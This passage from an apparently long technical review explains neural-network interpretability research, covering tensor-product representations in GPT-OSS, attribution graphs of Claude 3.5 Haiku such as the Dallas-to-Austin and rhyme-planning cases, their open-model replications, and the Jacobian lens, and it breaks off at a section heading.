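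Their simplest example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector. The other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every test list correctly.

They then chose a set of roles and trained the formula to imitate the encoder, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list. Finally, they gave the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's and counted how often it still wrote the whole list correctly.

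The result depends on how the roles are defined. In the list Q M Z C, the role of M could be "second from the left", "third from the right", both of these together, "between Q and Z", or simply "present", which ignores order. With roles that combined the left and right positions, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to start at the end. Counting only from the left and ignoring order both did poorly.

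The formula could easily have failed, because it allows only certain patterns. With roles that count from the left, for example, any vectors it produces must satisfy

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

and nothing forces a trained network to obey such a rule. This makes a good fit much more informative than one from the unrestricted maps that can match any algorithm to a network. Extra roles don't guarantee success either. The scheme based on neighbouring letters has 729 roles and the two-way scheme only 21, but the two-way scheme fitted better. And when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put lists into alphabetical order, so that the original order no longer mattered, the scheme that ignores order worked reasonably well.

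They repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. One network was a transformer whose decoder received only a single vector, so that vector had to encode the whole list. In 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, the two-way roles gave an average accuracy above 99%. The exception was the restricted transformer on reversal, which averaged 97.3%.

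However, a richer set of roles can fit a simpler code. If a network counted only from the left, the two-way formula could match it by giving the same vector to every role with the same left-hand position. So the 99.98% result shows that the two-way roles contain enough information, but not that the network counts in both directions. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to know whether any structure of this type would fit, and did not try to reduce the formula to what is needed to match each network.

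### Reading a sentence from its full stop

A language model keeps a vector for every token rather than compressing a sentence into one vector. But the full stop is the first token after the whole sentence, so its vector is a plausible place for a summary. McCoy and colleagues tested this in seven models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 XL, at five layers of each.

They first trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. It was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." It usually got more than 85% of word lists exactly right, and more than 50% of sentences with more varied grammar. Then they fed the same decoder with vectors from the formula. It was again always right on the simple sentences, and about as accurate on the lists as it had been with the real vectors.

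The researchers used the more varied sentences to test whether the structure was grammatical. They compared roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject", with roles based only on counting words from each end. Counting words worked much better, even when they trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead of the sentence itself. At the full stop, the models seem to store something more like a numbered list of words than the tree a linguist would draw.

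The decoder was a new network trained to extract this information, so the researchers also ran a test in which the language model itself had to work from the formula's vectors.

### Replacing the vectors in GPT-OSS

For that test they used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in four areas:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3;
- logic, choosing which conclusion follows from two premises such as "All gamblers are painters";
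- code, predicting the output of a short Python program;
- language, with three tasks that turn active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions.

They replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for every token whose vector varied between questions, then had GPT-OSS answer from the replacements. In the scheme that worked best, each token's vector stores that token and all the earlier ones. The role given to a stored token depends on its own place in the sentence and the place of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" includes "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun".

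Average accuracy with this scheme was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, and the gap was largest on arithmetic. Roles based on grammar or code layout did better than roles based on counting words, although the difference was small on the language tasks. They had not done better at the full stops. Schemes in which each vector stored only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine information about several tokens.

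The test counts right answers, and GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the logic questions right, so similar scores don't show that the formula leads the model to make the same mistakes. McCoy and colleagues also supplied much of the structure themselves, by using what they already knew about Python, logic and grammar to write the rules that give each token its role. Someone who didn't already understand a task could not apply the method in this form. For the code task, these rules produced 3,771 different roles. The number of roles doesn't fully explain the good fit, because on the logic questions the best scheme had fewer roles than the one that counted words.

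A bigger limitation is that the formula describes how the model stores the question, not the steps that lead to the answer. The researchers compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather rather than one who studies how feathers grow. In these experiments, every filler is a token from the input. For 7 + −6 × 3, the formula has a place for each digit but none for the intermediate result, −18. For the question about the animal that spins webs, it would have places for "webs" and "legs" but none for "spider". The replacement also bypasses most of the network's computation, because the researchers calculated the vectors for each layer directly instead of using each layer's output to compute the next.

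### Moving an adjective to another noun

Because the formula is a sum, the researchers could also test its parts one at a time, by subtracting one part from the network's own vector and adding another. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, they calculate

new vector = network's vector for Q M Z − part for "third: Z" + part for "third: U"

This worked almost every time on the letter networks. In GPT-OSS, replacing 3 with 8 in the representation of "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

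The more interesting edits keep every word but change the role of a word or phrase. McCoy and colleagues give the example "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". If they subtract "clever" as the adjective of the subject and add it as the adjective of the object, the network should produce the output it would give for "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the task that changes past tense to present, they scored edits in the opposite direction, from object to subject. These worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 89.2% for phrases such as "near the actor", and 95.8% for clauses such as "who helped the doctor". Across 31 types of edit on the six tasks, the average was 90.3%.

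Moving a word to another grammatical role also moves it along the sentence, so an edit might be changing only the word's position. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only position mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence should work on the other.

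In sentences like these, the swapped edits worked at most 7% of the time, compared with at least 94% for the correct ones. When clauses such as "who the professor stops" replaced "behind the tutor", the swapped edits worked up to 61% of the time. So the edits change grammatical structure, but position also matters in some sentences.

GPT-OSS also seems to store a word's role across more tokens than it does the word's identity. When the researchers edited only the changed word's vector, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well, because later tokens also carried information about where the word had been.

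### Pairings the formula had never seen

None of this rules out the "John-subject" units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. A network could have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and the formula might still fit by learning each pairing separately. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with two artificial encoders, one that used the tensor product formula and one that had a random vector for every pairing. DISCOVER fitted both well. The results differed only when they tested it on pairings left out of the fitting, where it succeeded on the first encoder and failed completely on the second.

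They therefore repeated the experiments on the trained networks with some pairings left out. For example, they fitted the formula to lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If a network used unrelated vectors for each pairing, the formula could place the missing letters correctly only by chance. With three unseen pairings in a list, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange the letters, so the chance of a correct placement would be one in six.

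The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the letter networks, for the seven language models at most layers, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. This is the best evidence in the study that the networks combine words and places in a consistent way. But the formula often needed an extra penalty during fitting to discourage it from learning each pairing separately. In three language models, accuracy on unseen pairings in the full-stop vectors was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. A formula can therefore fit the known examples well without capturing the system behind them. On arithmetic, the penalty raised accuracy with two unseen pairings from 8% to 43% in the examples used to tune it, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

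The networks had seen these pairings in training; the researchers left them out only when fitting the formula. The result therefore shows that a network stores familiar combinations systematically, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking why anyone who can understand one combination can also understand another. Trained networks often lack this ability. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to systematically store only the combinations it encounters in training. If so, its vectors could fit the formula for every combination researchers test, even if the network lacks the ability that the formula was meant to explain.

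### Variables in a pattern task

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied the steps of a computation instead of its stored input. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "sun hat sun", "door fish door", "pen cup". The next word should be "pen", because each example follows the pattern ABA. Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model was still right 95% of the time.

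The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example find the earlier word it repeats and record whether that word came first or second. In middle layers, a second group uses these records to predict that the next word will also repeat, say, the first word of its example. In later layers, a third group retrieves the first word of the unfinished example, "pen". Programmers would describe this as working with a variable and then looking up its value. A person who explained the answer as "the first word comes back at the end" would be giving a fairly similar account.

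To test the first two groups, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these, which I have shortened to one example each:

- "sun hat sun", "pen cup"
- "hat sun sun", "cup pen"

The right answer to both prompts is "pen", but "sun" repeats the first word in the first prompt and the second word in the second prompt. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt and replaced the chosen heads' output with their output from the second. If the heads carried particular words, the model should still favour "pen". If they carried the pattern, it should now lean towards "cup", the second word of the unfinished example. The model did lean towards "cup". Since that is the right answer to neither prompt, the heads can't simply have been passing on an answer. The score measures how far the model's preference moved, not how often its answer changed.

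Disabling the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when nearly all the heads were disabled. The middle group was largely separate from induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of the same word. This makes it less likely that the model was just repeating literal text.

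The evidence covers one model and two very simple patterns. The heads' outputs also kept some information about the particular words, so the variables were not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

### Whether approximate symbols count as symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn could take these results as support for their view, since networks that handle structured tasks seem to have developed something like symbols. Yang and colleagues partly agree but note that the model learned its mechanism, which counts against the view that symbol processing must be innate. The training text may have helped, because people who already use symbols wrote it.

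McCoy and colleagues defend a middle position that Smolensky proposed in 1988 and that they call limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. As evidence, they cite the failure of about one in ten edits in GPT-OSS. This is weak support, because an edit could also fail if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly.

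McCoy and colleagues' other evidence is a surprising result from the full stops. The decoder reproduced 71% of the varied sentences from GPT-OSS's own vectors in a middle layer, but 96% from the formula's imitations of those vectors, although it was trained only on the real ones. They conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a symbol structure, and that the formula removes the noise.

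But the language model may use information that is noise to a decoder that only has to copy out a sentence. GPT-OSS also has to predict the text that follows, which might depend on the sentence's tone or what it implies, and the formula has no roles for those. One could test this by putting the cleaned-up vectors back into the model and checking whether its predictions of the next sentence get better or worse.

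## Attribution graphs of a language model's reasoning

The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS represents every word in a question but no intermediate ideas, such as "spider". Anthropic had published a method for finding such ideas earlier, in March 2025. The method produces an attribution graph for a given prompt and the word that the model produces next. The graph's nodes include the features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how much each node contributed to the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

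### Replacing part of the network

After attention, each layer of a transformer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the layer's neurons and processes each token's vector separately. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to replace the MLPs with features. A transcoder suits this purpose because it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict its output, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders are unsuitable because they rewrite a vector as a sum of features without showing how the network computed it. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues had already used transcoders to trace circuits in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a similar approach.

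Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For example:

predicted output of layer 3 = what layer-1 features add + what layer-2 features add + what layer-3 features add

Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy is measured by the squared error summed over all layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

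Attribution graphs are shorter when features can write to many layers, as they do in a cross-layer transcoder. For example, a model given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" should continue with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for this prompt had a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

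A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to how the original makes its predictions.

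So the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, using values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token, they measure the gap between the real MLP output and the replacement's prediction, and add it back as a constant called an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and hold both fixed.

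By construction, the local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the difference even if the features were random.

### Drawing the graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, the route from one feature to another involves only addition and multiplication by constants. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is therefore simple to calculate:

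edge from s to t = a × (d₁·J₁·e + d₂·J₂·e + …)

Here a is the activation of s, each d is the vector that each unit of that activation adds at one layer, and e is the direction that t reads. Each J is a matrix that describes how the fixed attention and the residual stream transform the vector on its way to t.

Suppose that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and that for each unit it adds (0.5, 0) at one layer and (0.3, 0.2) at the next. A "Texas" feature at the same token reads the direction (1, 0.5) in a later layer. If nothing alters the vectors on the way, the edge is

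4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

The edges into the "Texas" feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Edges can start from features, prompt tokens or error terms, and they end at features or candidate next tokens. No edges lead into an error term, so the graph can't show what produced it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers next prune the graph. For each node, they convert the incoming edges to shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether each effect is positive or negative. To measure a node's influence, they multiply the shares along each of its paths to the output and add up the results. Suppose "Texas" supplies half the input to a feature for saying "Austin", which in turn supplies 40% of the input to the output. That path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If "Texas" also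 supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten.

Hundreds of nodes may remain. A researcher labels the features and groups those with similar roles into "supernodes", which become the boxes of the final diagram. In one case, the model had to complete the acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers put all three in one box.

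### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" box feeds a "Texas" box, and a "capital" box feeds a "say a capital" box. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the probability of "Austin". A person explaining the answer would probably mention the same steps.

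The full graph also contains direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. The shortcut may come from memorized sentences that mention both cities. Someone who saw only the diagram, which omits the shortcut, might assume that the answer depended entirely on Texas.

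Because the graph describes a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their usual activation, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.

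They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting other places also worked, though some that are not US states required stronger activation. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into this circuit.

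This is the same kind of test as swapping "spider" for "ant". It is good evidence that the later layers can look up a capital from whatever state is represented, which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not do. But the test doesn't measure how much each route contributes to the normal answer. The researchers suppressed the representation of one state and forced in another, and a strong enough intervention could override the shortcut even if the shortcut usually contributes much of the answer.

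### Planning a rhyme

In another case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced back from "rabbit", they found important features on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which in turn activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

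To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also drew a graph for "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features contributed to features for comparisons, so they seemed to affect the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to wording that would lead to "habit".

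In a random sample of 25 poems, forcing the concept "rabbit" or "green" into the model made it end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally ended the next line with "peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "a lone white rabbit".

Neither word rhymes with "light", so the interventions were strong enough to override the rhyme scheme. They show that features on the line break *can* determine how a line ends. The suppression tests are better evidence that these features normally do so, because the model switched to a candidate that was already active. The feature labelled "rabbit" may also stand for the kind of animal as well as the word, since one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues print for it ends with "a timid hare".

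The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may not have learned features for the words the model had planned.

### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from error terms. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output. *Replacement* is stricter and counts only influence traced from the prompt's tokens all the way to the output. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The other 39% of the influence on the answer started from error terms, which nobody can label. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was only 0.37.

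The researchers also checked whether the graphs predict what happens when someone changes a feature in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed. The correlation between the graph's ranking of these effects and the measured ranking was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some agreement is almost automatic, because the researchers keep attention fixed in the original model too, so the direct effect of one feature on the next nearly has to match. They say the informative test is whether indirect effects match as well. For example, if the graph shows Dallas exciting Texas and Texas exciting "say Austin", then suppressing Dallas in the original model should weaken "say Austin".

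A broader test suggests that the local replacement model becomes less accurate at layers further from a change. The researchers made the same change to the original model and its local replacement, then compared the effects at each layer. One layer later, the two models' activations had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew a lot over further layers. This is a problem for graphs of reasoning, which are most interesting when they contain several steps.

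The case studies still passed their tests, but the tests were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, checked only whether effects went in the expected direction, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. To change the answer, they often had to push features well below zero or far above their normal activation. They suspect this is because the features capture the real mechanisms incompletely.

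Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence that a model sometimes works through nameable intermediate steps, but not evidence of how often it does.

### What a graph leaves out

Unusual prompts tend to produce more error terms. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

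The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which seem to be active by default. When the question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them. The model then answers partly because these features are off, but the graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered.

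Each graph also covers only one prompt, and it is hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In another case, they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and labelled 27 features as shared between languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Two graphs of the same mechanism could therefore have largely different nodes.

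In principle, the transcoder's weights describe how features affect each other on any prompt. But many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Filtering these out helps, but Ameisen and colleagues still found most connections hard to interpret.

The most serious omission is attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model copied from that word and not another. The method holds attention fixed, which makes the edges easy to calculate but leaves out that explanation. The researchers found many prompts where this made the graphs essentially useless.

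### Tracing attention as well

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. An attention head decides where to look by giving each earlier token a score. Apart from some leftover terms for biases and errors, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (activation of a feature at the current token × activation of a feature at the earlier token × a fixed weight for that pair)

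The largest terms show which pairs of features caused the head to attend where it did. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model suggested generic names for aunts.

Another example was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because the letter B appeared in the prompt. When Kamath and colleagues included attention, they found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. They couldn't fully explain how the feature arises, because error terms hid part of the path.

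The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, as a person might describe doing, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads respond when the stated colour fits the fruit and others when it clashes, so the model can answer without first representing the correct colour. When the researchers made the heads respond to "red" instead of "yellow", the answer changed from yes to no.

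To work out which heads carry each edge, this extension uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. The effects that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt studied. A head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others, so a high score for "Sally" doesn't fully explain why the other tokens received less attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which a head compares tokens into a few readable components, and finds that scores are high when features of both tokens line up in the same component.

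### Repeating the work on open models

Few outsiders could check the Haiku graphs, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for drawing attribution graphs of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They repeated the Dallas case on Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, and again found features for Texas. They multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

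The replication makes the result less likely to be a quirk of Haiku, but it was not fully independent, since two of the four researchers had also worked on the original papers. It also used the same question.

Other groups have taken up the method. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies it to multilingual models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma that also accepts images. Computing time is one obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on a high-end graphics processor takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library intended to make this training easier to scale.

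### Grouping and naming the nodes

The diagrams that most readers see depend heavily on human choices. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They don't score the final diagrams, because the researchers deliberately leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. They also don't measure whether the groups make sense, and leave readers to judge.

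A label may describe only what a feature contributes to one prompt. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. A feature in the box for Michael Jordan and other celebrities responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Such labels can be reasonable, since the diagram is about a single prompt, but McDermott's warning about suggestive names still applies. In two-digit addition, where the researchers could check every possible input, they found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text examples.

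Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced the human judgement with fixed rules. Their program checks which words activate each feature in four or five variations of the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature in Gemma-2 2B was active on "is", which could mean it detected that word. In the variations it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", just before the word "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)".

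They compared their diagram with one that people had made for the same graph:

| | Made by people | Made by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 21 | 458 |
| Named groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The program's diagram scores higher partly because it includes far more features. The human-made diagram is easier to understand, but it covers less than a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

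Birardi and Paulo also tested the groups by swapping states, trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states. The program's groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin worked for 40 states, about as well as the human groups, which worked for 38. Random features worked for none. But a swap counted as a success if any combination of groups worked, including the group for the answer itself, so some swaps may have succeeded by promoting "Austin" directly, without involving Texas. The method was also less reliable on other subjects. It worked on 73% of all pairs of states but only 19% of pairs in a test about painters.

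In a 2026 study, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen returned to rhyme planning with stricter criteria. They counted a feature as a plan only if it predicted a word before the model wrote it and had a causal effect on that word, regardless of whether the feature's name sounded right.

Arora and colleagues drew graphs of neurons instead of transcoder features. This avoids both the error terms that come from imperfect features and the need to train a second network. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

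Strikingly, a different model and different units gave the same six boxes, but the researchers knew Anthropic's diagram when they chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand. Some of the names also fit their neurons loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a system, ADAG, to group and describe neurons automatically.

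The interventions are better evidence than the names of the neuron groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Intervening on five of the six groups could change the model's top answer to the Dallas question. Intervening on the sixth, "state", could not, though a person would probably include that step in the explanation.

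## Reading and swapping the concepts a model is ready to name

A person names each node of an attribution graph by looking at what activates it or what it promotes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic published the work in July 2026, and most of the experiments use its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

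### The theory behind the search

The researchers based what they looked for on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain human consciousness. On this theory, specialized processors do most of the brain's work, such as recognizing faces and keeping our balance, in parallel and without our awareness. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. Some of those processors produce speech, which is why people can report what they are conscious of. People can also hold that information in mind and use it in unfamiliar tasks. The workspace holds very little at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that information enters it suddenly. After about a quarter of a second, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off what they call ignition, a burst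 of self-amplifying activity across the brain, while the response to a weaker stimulus soon dies away.

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether a language model also has a small set of representations that it can report, reason with and put to many uses, alongside much more processing that it can't report. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### How the lens works

A model chooses its next word by comparing the last layer's vector with a stored vector for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, a step called the unembedding. The simplest way to read a middle layer is to apply the unembedding there, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This method, the logit lens, works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, because they represent the same things in different directions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with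 the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

The J-lens instead measures what the remaining layers do to a small change. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for how much each number in the last layer changes per unit of change in each number in the middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over many positions:

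J = average of (change in the last layer, at this token or a later one ÷ small change in the middle layer)

They used a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

Suppose that both layers have only two numbers. Raising the first number in the middle layer by 0.01 raises the last layer's numbers by 0.02 and 0.01 on average, and raising the second by 0.01 raises them by 0 and 0.03. If the middle layer holds (2, −0.5), the estimate for the last layer is

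2 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 3) = (4, 0.5)

Suppose the unembedding scores "spider" by adding the two numbers and "ant" by subtracting the second from the first. "Spider" gets 4.5 and "ant" gets 3.5. The logit lens applies the same scoring directly to the middle-layer vector, (2, −0.5), which gives 1.5 for "spider" and 2.5 for "ant" and reverses their order. The dot product of the middle-layer vector with (3, 3) is 4.5, the same as the unembedding's score for "spider", so (3, 3) is the J-lens direction for "spider" in that layer. The direction for "ant" is (1, −3).

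Averaging matters because a single prompt would mix an activation's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. When the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has, strengthening the "spider" activation slightly makes "8" more likely, but only because the question is about legs. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages should leave the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

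The tuned lens's training objective leads it to predict the model's answer early, which hides the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red" because the planet in question was Mars, the top word in the J-lens list went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the network. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found those concepts more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens, although its lead over the logit lens was sometimes small. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word through most of the network, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage.

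### The J-space and the swap

Every word in the vocabulary has a J-lens direction in each layer. The vocabulary has more words than an activation vector has numbers, so combining enough word directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such combination.

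Activations vary from one text or position to another, and the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of that variance. By this measure, at least 90% of what a model represents is something other than words it is ready to say.

The J-space also holds fewer distinct ideas than words. About 25 word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, but many of them are related. When a model had read only "shark", the active directions included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer.

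Researchers can also use the directions to swap one concept for another. They exchange the amounts of the two concepts in an activation, as in the earlier two-number example with spider and ant, and leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Unlike an interchange intervention, the swap doesn't need a second run of the model to supply the new value.

### Naming what it has chosen

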